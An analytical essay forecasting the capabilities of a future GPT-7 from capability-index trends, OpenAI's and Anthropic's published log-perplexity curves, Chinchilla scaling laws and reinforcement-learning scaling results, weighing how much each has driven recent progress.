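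Washington drew the wrong lesson from a model that hadn't tested larger pretraining runs at all. Four months later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1.

### GPT-6 Astra and the size of the steps

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. Epoch AI later scored the model at 167.

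The index score rose about 24 points in the 2.4 years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 10 a year. It rose 17 points in the just under 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 a year. GPT-4's score was 125.8 in an earlier edition of the index and is 126.2 in the September 2026 edition, but this difference doesn't affect the comparison.

Progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since then, including after GPT-5. The average of 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 combines two very different periods. OpenAI gained less than 3 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then 21 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, or about 17 a year.

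Most of each gain also came from models released before the new whole-numbered one. The table compares the score of each new whole-numbered model with that of the previous one, and with the best score that the same company (or, for Claude, the same product line) had reached just before. All values come from Epoch AI's September table, except the 167 for Astra.

| New model | Previous whole number | Best score just before | New score | Total gain | Gain that came with the new number |
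|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4: 126.2 | o3-pro: 147.5 | 150.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5: 150.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | 167 | 17 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4: 143.0 | Claude Opus 4.8: 157.7 | 161.6 | 18.6 | 3.9 |

Astra's last 5 points look unremarkable given the time they took. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, 133 days before Astra, and at the recent rate of 14 points a year the best score should rise by 5.1 points in that time. Astra looks better compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it directly replaced. Sol scored 161.1 in July, so Astra gained almost 6 points in eight weeks, when the trend would have given about 2. But the comparison with GPT-5.5 Pro seems fairer, because Sol hadn't raised OpenAI's best score. GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, was already slightly ahead of it.

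These differences are uncertain by a point or two. According to ProPakistani (2026), Epoch AI listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 160 in June. By September its score had risen to 161.7 because new results had changed the fit. With the June score, about 7 of Astra's 17 points would have come with the new model number.

### A second index gives two answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, at first found almost no improvement in overall intelligence from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch post lists their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as 60.9 for Sol and 61.2 for Astra. Three Claude models scored higher than both. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces the company's launch-day assessment that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance on the index, but that higher prices outweighed the saving.

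Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points on a revised version of the index, 6 more than Sol and tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1. The same models all scored lower than before because the revised index used different tests.

The choice of tests matters this much because Astra improved so unevenly. In OpenAI's results, its score on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, rose from Sol's 22.4% to 64.6%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, it rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 94.6% to 96.0%, but that test was already nearly saturated. Saturation can't explain the small gains on LifeSciBench, where Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%, or on OpenAI's internal medicinal chemistry test, where Astra scored 49.3% and Sol 47.4%. An index with enough tests like those two would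 show very little progress.

Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra*, on launch day, that OpenAI had reported most of these benchmark results itself. Artificial Analysis has since run some of the benchmarks independently and confirmed a gain of nearly 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work through typed commands. But on DeepSWE, a programming test, OpenAI reported that Astra scored slightly higher than Sol (74.1% to 72.7%), while Artificial Analysis found that it scored lower (68% to 72%).

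Astra also got worse at some kinds of work. On GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis rated it about 45 Elo points below Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means Astra's work would beat Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra took only 24 turns per task, against Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. But on AA-Briefcase, which imitates projects lasting several weeks, Astra rated about 90 points above Sol, which means its work would win about 63% of the time.

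The effort setting can affect a model's score more than the generation does. On a still later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at 43 on low effort and 57 on maximum. That 14-point difference is more than twice the gap between Astra and Sol at maximum effort.

The Epoch index probably measures the overall gain better, because it draws on more benchmarks and has a stable scale. But the near-tie at launch shows that a 17-point gain doesn't mean equal improvement at everything.

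### How earlier forecasts turned out

Sceptics and optimists both made forecasts precise enough to grade, though some only just.

Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, suspected in November 2024 that "the labs will continue to be disappointed as they scale up transformer-based models". (A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.) Lee was right about GPT-4.5, but his forecast was wrong if read literally, because reasoning models are transformers too and developers scaled up their training in 2025 with great success. The best ECI score rose from 142.7 at the end of 2024 to 155.1 in December 2025. His earlier guess was more accurate. In December 2023 he wrote that further progress might require significant changes so that models could reason more effectively about abstract concepts, and OpenAI released o1-preview nine months later. Whether that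 was a "significant change" or more of the same paradigm also depends on definitions.

On 5 March 2025, a week after GPT-4.5, Ruthenis published a more careful sceptical forecast, *A Bear Case* (2025). He expected progress to continue, but with steeply diminishing returns and less and less connection to what people mean by "getting generally smarter". He thought that no known way of improving the models was enough to reach AGI, and that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 had turned out largely as he expected.

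ECI rose about as fast after GPT-5 as in the year before it, so it shows no sign of diminishing returns over time. That part of the forecast has done badly. The rest is hard to check, because ECI doesn't measure returns on money spent, and an average of benchmarks can't test Ruthenis's claim about AGI, which is still open.

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* forecast that if GPT-5 didn't unlock the ability to do research, growth would slow for some time towards historical rates, because data centers would run into limits on land, energy and construction time. Most gains would then come from better software, and much less than before from higher spending. The forecast was partly right about the source of the gains, since GPT-5 seems to have beaten GPT-4.5 with less training compute. But measured capability did not slow down. The forecast also assumed that GPT-5 would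 be the next huge training run, which it wasn't, so the forecast's starting point is hard to identify.

By contrast, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treated that year's results as evidence of continued "pretty fast progress" and against the idea that AI had plateaued shortly after GPT-4. It saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the following two years. More than half of that period has passed, and this describes the ECI trend well. The essay also noted that its forecast could be wrong if continued RL on a pretrained model of fixed quality gave diminishing returns. The scores don't show diminishing returns so far, possibly because the pretrained models also improved. OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling again with GPT-5.3.

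Epoch AI predicted in the title of its article on GPT-5's training compute that GPT-6 "probably won't" use less training compute than the model before it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this prediction, because the company hasn't published a figure, but the mention of big bets on pretraining suggests that it was right.

The most precise forecast comes from the trend line in Epoch AI's index, based on data from 1 September 2026, two days before Astra came out. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which is 1.7 points above the line and well inside the interval. Simple extrapolation therefore succeeded, but the interval is nearly 9 points wide. Newspapers would have called it a disaster if GPT-6 had scored slightly below Claude Fable 5's 162.5, yet the forecast would still have counted as a success.

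Sceptics were often right that particular models would disappoint, but usually wrong when they inferred from this that progress would slow. People who extended the recent trend did better in 2025 and 2026, the only two years in which their forecasts could be tested. But a trend doesn't show when it will end, so their record supports a forecast for GPT-7 only if the causes of the trend persist.

### Why a new number is weak evidence

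OpenAI decides which model gets a whole number, and it can decide after seeing the test results. If a model disappoints, the company can call it 4.5 and save the 5 for something better. GPT-5 will then beat GPT-4 almost regardless of how well the training method works.

Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 12 points a year, and it gives a model a new whole number when that model is 12 points better than the last one to get one. Customers then see a new generation every year. If the rate of improvement halves, they wait two years for each generation, but each is still 12 points better than the last, so a chart with one bar per generation looks the same as before.

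This is why "GPT-7 will be better than GPT-6" is a safe prediction, and why its coming true would be only weak evidence that progress is holding up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks progress is equally likely to be holding up or fading. If it is holding up, there is a 99% chance that GPT-7 will beat GPT-6. If it is fading, the chance is still perhaps 95%, because OpenAI would delay a model that wasn't better or give it a different name. Seeing a better GPT-7 should then raise the person's confidence that progress is holding up from 50% to 51%. A gain of 14 points within a year would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of that gain is 60% when progress is holding up and 15% when it is fading, seeing it should raise the person's confidence from 50% to 80%.

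The selection isn't strict. GPT-5 got its number even though it was only 2.5 points ahead of o3-pro, perhaps because OpenAI wanted one name for a confusing set of products. Companies also face pressure from competitors, investors and customers, so they can't wait indefinitely for a model that deserves the name. And they may hold back a good model for reasons unrelated to its scores, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. This makes the number less reliable in both directions. A weak GPT-7 wouldn't prove that the method had failed, just as GPT-5's modest lead over o3-pro didn't.

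The release dates show how loosely the version numbers follow the technology. GPT-2 came 248 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 came 469 days after that, and GPT-4 another 1,020 days later. The wait roughly doubled each time, and if that had continued, GPT-5 would have arrived in September 2028. It took 877 days, and GPT-6 took another 392. If OpenAI had released Orion as GPT-5, as it reportedly planned, the model of August 2025 might well have been called GPT-6 and Astra GPT-7, with the same capabilities.

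## Whether pretraining is still improving

Log-perplexity is a better guide to pretraining than version numbers, because it measures how well the underlying network predicts text it has never seen, whereas OpenAI can choose which model to call GPT-7. Until recently, outsiders had to guess at it. When reports spread in late 2024 that large training runs had disappointed, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* had to rely on press leaks, price lists and the models that companies had promised but not released. OpenAI published its own measurements on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

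OpenAI's figures barely changed between 2023 and late 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. This is surprising because the standard theory predicts that the curve will flatten.

### What scaling laws predict

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the loss followed a simple formula, which people usually call the Chinchilla law after a model from the same project:

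L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the log-perplexity, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. (Nobody can know for certain that "I really like" will end in "chocolate".) The second and third terms are the penalties for limited network size and limited data. They shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant.

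The DeepMind researchers estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Those values belong to their own text and tokenizer, so nobody should compare them with OpenAI's numbers, but they show how the formula behaves. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data cost a hundred times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla itself, the formula gives:

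| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.123 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.722 | 0.031 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute yields about half the improvement of the one before. Since each increase also adds a hundred times as much compute as the last, the improvement per added operation falls to about a two-hundredth of what it was.

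If a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the law therefore predicts a smaller fall in loss each year. If the curve gets steeper instead, the developer's compute may have started to grow much faster, its researchers may have found methods that change the constants in the formula, or the measurement may have changed.

### OpenAI's measurements

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of the training data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI already relied on loss on its own code when it built GPT-4.5, because public tests turn up too often in training data.

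Log-perplexity measures how well a model could compress text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that anyone can turn a predictive model into a lossless compressor, a program that shrinks a file without losing any of it. Dividing log-perplexity by the natural log of 2 gives the number of bits the compressor needs for each token. The values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from Kaplan's article, as ITHome reports them, and the rest come from OpenAI.

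| Base model | Public release | Log-perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 | from February 2026 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by November 2026 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| Unreleased internal model | none | 0.73 | 1.05 |

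GPT-6.2 Astra would compress OpenAI's code into a file about 16% smaller than GPT-4 would. GPT-4o would have saved less than 1%.

GPT-4.5 is an outlier. It reached 0.876 a full year before GPT-5.3 Codex reached 0.87, so in early 2025 OpenAI could already build a better predictor than the models it mostly sold. The first part of the 2026 improvement only brought its regular models up to the level of that very expensive one.

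A larger model costs more to run. In late 2024, as Understanding AI noted, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. A company that can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one has little reason to offer the larger one. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had done this with the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus. According to the firm, the model had trained well and improved as the scaling laws predicted, but Anthropic kept it in-house to write training data and grade answers for Sonnet.

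OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ operations, which would have kept up the old trend, would probably have used half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You thought that "would be pretty irresponsible". The flat stretch therefore looks more like a choice about money and chips than a limit of pretraining.

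Microsoft has provided one outside check on the level OpenAI has reached. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company had tested the base model of its MAI-2 on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and measured 0.819. In the statement thezvi quotes, Suleyman says this is in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. A second company has thus gone well below GPT-4.5's level. But one measurement can't show how fast Microsoft has been improving, so it supports only the level of OpenAI's curve, not its slope.

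### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's curve can't go on the same chart, because Anthropic used its own tokenizer and test text. Kaplan published it mainly to show how much reinforcement learning adds at equal loss. Only the improvement from each Claude model to the next can be compared. Before Anthropic published anything, thezvi argued that this would be enough to start with, because the trend within one family of models matters most.

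Anthropic's curve does match OpenAI's in one part, the plateau. It is almost flat across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between June 2024 and February 2025, in the middle of OpenAI's own flat stretch. Perhaps Anthropic kept nearly the same base model for all three and improved only the post-training. Because the two companies used different tests, the match makes it less likely that the plateau was a peculiarity of OpenAI's test. But it isn't evidence about the steep part of the curve, which is the part in dispute.

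### How fast the loss is falling

In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain summarise OpenAI's series with two straight lines. The first falls by 0.022 a year, and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year. Their sevenfold acceleration is the ratio of the two slopes.

The internal model stood at 0.73 when OpenAI published its chart, so it had to fall another 0.03 to reach the top of Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, and 0.05 to reach the bottom. Dividing these distances by the yearly rate of decline gives the number of years it will take, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of rate.

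| Assumed fall per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (METR's line since February 2026) | end of January 2027 | mid-March 2027 |
| 0.065 (average since ChatGPT's launch) | May 2027 | late August 2027 |
| 0.022 (METR's line before February 2026) | April 2028 | March 2029 |

These dates are for an internal OpenAI model. The best released model is 0.03 behind, which is about ten weeks at the fast rate. If that rate holds, GPT-7's base model could well be inside the window or below it.

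The fast line should be trusted only so far. It can't hold in the long run, because it reaches a loss of zero in the summer of 2031, which would mean that the model predicted every token of OpenAI's code perfectly. It is also based on a handful of models released within a single year. Finally, researchers placed the bend in February 2026 after seeing the curve turn there, and a line fitted after a visible turn will usually look steep.

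The chart's dates also make the end of the curve look too steep. Raschka notes that it places models by "release or evaluation date". A released model has usually spent months in post-training and safety tests after pretraining, but the internal model is plotted at the date OpenAI evaluated it. A straight line from GPT-5.3 Codex to the internal model falls by about 0.18 a year. If OpenAI released that model four months after evaluating it, and the chart used the release date, the line would fall by about 0.12 a year. This is still more than five times the old rate, so the bend would remain, but the choice of date can move the forecast by months.

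The slow line is also poorly supported, because most of its fall comes from the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months apart. The series looks more like a drop, a long plateau and another drop than a slow decline followed by a fast one. If so, 2026 is not so unusual, and another plateau could follow.

### Whether the shape is an artefact

Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. One way to test this is to work out how large an error each possible flaw in the measurement could cause.

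OpenAI's test set is small, but random noise is probably too small to matter. All the models read the same code, so a hard file is hard for all of them. Suppose the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, and the test has only 10,000 independent tokens. The uncertainty in the average difference is then 1/√10,000, or 0.01, while the loss fell by 0.11 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The bigger risk is that a small test may be narrow. One company's code uses the same libraries and conventions throughout, and a model could get better at those without getting much better at anything else.

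The tokenizer is a more serious worry, though it distorts the curve in an unexpected place. OpenAI used a token vocabulary called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then moved to a larger one, o200k, with GPT-4o. thezvi worries that the published values may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary splits the same code into fewer tokens, so each token carries more of the total uncertainty and the average loss per token goes up. If o200k needs 5% fewer tokens (an assumed figure), GPT-4's 0.91 would be about 0.96 on the new scale.

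In that case the switch hid real progress. GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, and the plateau would look more like a slope. METR's sevenfold acceleration would shrink to about four- or fivefold. But the steep fall in 2026 would remain. A tokenizer change alone could explain that fall only if OpenAI had switched to a tokenizer that needs 14% more tokens for the same code, which would make its models slower and more expensive to run.

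Companies could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Suleyman also suggests this and calls it bits per byte. In the earlier chocolate example, the total loss is about 11.3 bits whether or not the tokenizer splits the last word. The model had to predict 22 characters, counting spaces, so the loss is 0.51 bits per character with both tokenizers.

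A change in the training data is harder to rule out. OpenAI's test contains only code. If the company put more code into pretraining, its models would predict code better even if they learned nothing new about history or medicine. Raschka, who thinks the improvement is real, lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. The effect could be large. Willison (2024) quoted an OpenAI researcher who had trained many models and concluded that, given enough size and training time, how a model turns out is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". That is surely too strong, but it is a reason to ask what changed in the data before crediting more sophisticated changes.

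Developers had a commercial motive to add code in 2026, when much of their business was in programming. OpenAI has published results on only one kind of text, and Magnusson and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to other kinds. The main evidence of wider gains is Pachocki's mathematics example, which doesn't separate the base model's contribution from that of post-training.

Contamination would mean that the training data included some of the test code, or something very close to it. OpenAI takes care to prevent direct copies, but indirect leaks are harder to stop, since engineers publish some of their code, reuse it elsewhere and copy patterns from public projects. The older models are also at a disadvantage if the snapshot is recent, because GPT-4 can't have been trained on a library written in 2025. Microsoft's result is some evidence against contamination, because MAI-2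 scored 0.819 and leaks inside OpenAI wouldn't have helped it. It is weaker evidence against an effect of age, since MAI-2 is also a new model.

Ord's objection therefore seems right about the details, in that the tokenizer may have exaggerated the plateau and extra code in the training data may have exaggerated the fall. But neither effect makes it likely that OpenAI's base models stood still in 2026, and they probably improved. The evidence is still much too weak to support the claim that "text prediction is improving seven times faster."

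### What could have caused a real fall

The simplest cause would be larger models trained on more data. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would make it possible to check this. Without that chart, GPT-4.5 can be used for a rough estimate. OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute for it as for GPT-4, and log-perplexity fell by 0.034. If every further tenfold increase lowered log-perplexity by another 0.034, which is more than the scaling law predicts, getting from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 would take about 3.4 tenfold increases, or 2,600 times the compute of GPT-4.5.

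No company could have increased its compute 2,600-fold in that time. If the world's AI computing capacity grows about fivefold a year, it grew about fifteenfold between the two models. So either better methods produced most of the improvement or the figures aren't comparable. The estimate depends heavily on the tokenizer. If GPT-4's real value on the new scale was 0.96, the tenfold increase produced an improvement of about 0.08, and the same calculation gives 26 times the compute instead of 2,600. OpenAI could plausibly have achieved most of that with new data centers and the rest with better methods.

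Better methods clearly help, as Anthropic's relatively small training runs of 2026 suggest. In the formula, a better algorithm or cleaner data lowers A and B, so the same compute gives a smaller loss. Such gains come irregularly, and researchers may find three in a year and then none.

The Information has reported that GPT-6 Astra has a looped architecture. An ordinary transformer passes each token once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, while a looped one passes the token through some of the same layers several times. For example, running a block of 20 layers four times lets the network do as much computation as 80 layers before each prediction, while storing the parameters of only 20.

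A loop could lower log-perplexity because it does extra computation inside the network before the next token appears. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning can't do this, since it helps only after the model has written its thoughts down. If the report is right, some of Astra's improvement may come from moving reasoning out of the text and into the base model.

The loop can't be the whole explanation, though. Log-perplexity had already fallen to 0.87 in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol was probably near 0.82 in the summer, before OpenAI released Astra. A new architecture tends to lower the curve only once. Developers can run the loop more times, but each pass uses compute, and after that they need another idea. If looping produced much of the fall from 0.82 to 0.76, then extending METR's line into 2027 means assuming that OpenAI will find something equally good every few months.

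Pachocki thinks AI might do the finding. Free Press Journal reports OpenAI as saying that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, though the company credits the steep curve mainly to people and compute. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic that gave automation a larger role. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

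The two accounts are compatible, because METR was studying overall capability at Anthropic and OpenAI was explaining its own pretraining loss. But they have different implications for GPT-7. A gain from a new data center or a clever architecture is hard to repeat on schedule, whereas one from AI researchers might repeat faster, since each better model would help build the next. OpenAI has the best view of the training runs, and its explanation supports simple extrapolation less than METR's does.

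### The unknown floor

Nobody knows the value of E for OpenAI's code. Pachocki concedes this only in passing, but it matters because the compute needed for any further improvement depends on how much loss is left to remove.

Suppose the loss above the floor halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, as it does in the Chinchilla table. Better methods count as extra compute. The table gives the increase in compute that the last big improvement would have required for several guesses at the floor, and the increase needed to get from GPT-6.2 Astra to the middle of Pachocki's window.

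| Assumed floor | From 0.87 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 32 times | 46 times |
| 0.7 | 1,000 times | impossible |

If the floor is 0.5, the next step is slightly easier than the last one, but if it is 0.7, no base model will ever reach the middle of the window. OpenAI's published numbers fit either case, as long as the company's methods improved enough to make up the difference.

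Estimating the floor from a period of slow progress would have given a badly wrong answer in 2025. In the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute, and its loss was 0.034 lower. If 0.034 was 29% of what remained, GPT-4 was only 0.12 above the floor, and the floor was about 0.79. When GPT-4.5 came out, this calculation would have suggested that pretraining was nearly finished, but GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already below 0.79.

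### What a lower loss is worth

Even with a correct forecast of the loss, we wouldn't know what GPT-7 will be able to do. Loss and ability are strongly connected on average. When *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared many language models, their average benchmark scores fell close to a straight line against how well they compressed text. But any particular skill could still be much better or worse than expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, is quoted by thezvi as saying of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

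The connection is loose because log-perplexity weights every token equally. Most tokens in a program are routine, such as brackets, indentation and recently used variable names. Suppose a program of 1,000 tokens contains one difficult decision, and a new model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 50%. The program now works half the time instead of almost never, but the average loss falls by only log(50)/1,000, or about 0.004. A model that became slightly better at predicting how OpenAI's engineers indent their code could reduce its loss by the same amount without becoming more useful.

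The results of 2026 fit this loose connection. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in February, but GPT-6 Astra scored less than 2 points above Epoch AI's existing trend line in September. Reinforcement learning may have been contributing less by then, with better pretraining making up for it, or much of the improvement in loss may have been specific to code. A better base model may also take time to become a better product, since developers need to rebuild the post-training around it. Anthropic's results give some support to this last explanation. thezvi concedes that, on public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. Including the newest internal models raises the estimate to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

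## How far reinforcement learning can go

OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though their log-perplexity barely changed. thezvi concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A forecast for GPT-7 therefore also needs an estimate of how much more reinforcement learning can add and how much that would cost.

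### Better models at the same loss

The most direct evidence comes from models that predict text about equally well but were trained differently after pretraining. In the table, the log-perplexities and the scores on Anthropic's in-house index are Kaplan's, as reported by ITHome. The last column gives scores on Epoch AI's public index; o3's score is from an earlier edition.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
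|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

From GPT-4o to o3, log-perplexity fell by only 0.002, but the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points in eleven months. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, log-perplexity fell by fourteen times as much, but the score rose by only 10 points. A speed limit based on log-perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, so Kaplan thinks it would be a poor limit on its own.

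Anthropic built its index itself and was arguing against a rival's proposal, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's index also shows a larger gain over GPT-4o for o3 (18 points) than for GPT-4.5 (9 points), though the gap is slightly smaller than on Anthropic's index.

The Claude models show a smaller version of it. They gained 10 points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet at almost the same loss, and 7 of those points came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

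RL may not account for all of these points. Two networks with equal loss predict text equally well, but they may still be different networks. Developers also change the fine-tuning examples, and some add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts more text, chosen to prepare it for RL. o1 also thinks for much longer than GPT-4o before it answers. Ord has calculated that when OpenAI and others first turned base models into reasoning models, most of the improvement came from longer thinking, with chains of thought about 30 times as long in his example, and that RL gave a smaller boost at a fixed length.

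But RL made the longer thinking useful. A model that hasn't learned to check its work and drop a bad approach gains little from another 10,000 tokens. It is therefore hard to tell how much RL and longer thinking each contributed to the score.

The gains continued after o3. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, 26 points above GPT-4o after 19 months, or about 17 points a year. OpenAI gained 7.6 of those points in the six months after o3-pro came out in June 2025. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so the rate over that short period is rough. Still, there is no clear sign that improvement at a fixed loss was running out before OpenAI's base models began to improve again in 2026. Since then, pretraining and reinforcement learning have both been changing, and OpenAI hasn't published anything that would separate their effects.

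### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

Outsiders can do better with open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and measure the log-perplexity. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) measured it for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters.

He ran each base model on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the results so that differences between tokenizers didn't matter. Then he fitted a simple formula:

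ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

Here c is the estimated number of extra points a model scores if it comes out a year later with an equally good base. Ivanov found 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Two models with the same log-perplexity, one from the start of his period and one from the end, should therefore be about 10 points apart. Over the same reasoning era, the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov's 6.9 points are 52% of that, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

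The formula fits well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores, but it is based on only 19 models. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. Restricting the data to models from one company can change the estimate considerably, although 52% stays within the error bars.

A more basic limit is that the release date stands for everything that improved with time except log-perplexity. That includes RL, better fine-tuning, longer thinking and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Only a company that is behind can copy some progress this way, so 52% could be too high for OpenAI or Anthropic. On the other hand, OpenAI gained about 17 points a year while its log-perplexity barely changed, which suggests that 6.9 is too low. Some of that gain came from the one-time jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, which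 Ivanov's sample excludes because every model in it already reasons.

Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models. If it does, and pretraining stopped improving, the recent gain of 14 points a year would drop to about 7. That is nearly the same as the 6 points a year gained by models without reasoning, so a GPT-7 built on an unimproved base would seem to support the people who expect a slowdown.

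Ivanov also got nearly the same result from web text as from code, which makes it less of a worry that OpenAI's code-only test makes recent models look better than they are. His result doesn't rule out that problem in OpenAI's own curve.

### One speed-up at each company

RL seems to have changed the rate of progress, at least at OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the Epoch index accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor of two. Progress was roughly steady before and after each break.

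METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI doing research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause couldn't simply be that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI research assistants, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic has only caught up with a change OpenAI had already made, Claude 6 should continue at the new rate. If AI research is responsible, progress could speed up again.

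Anthropic was already doing serious RL by February 2025, which is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Kaplan attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains to RL, and they came well before the break. The explanation could still be right if Anthropic's RL was small in early 2025 and grew later that year, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

### A curve with a ceiling

Past gains don't show how much is left. For pretraining, developers have had scaling laws since 2020 and can predict the result of a large run from small ones. Nothing comparable existed for RL until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour.)

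Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with known answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. This pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

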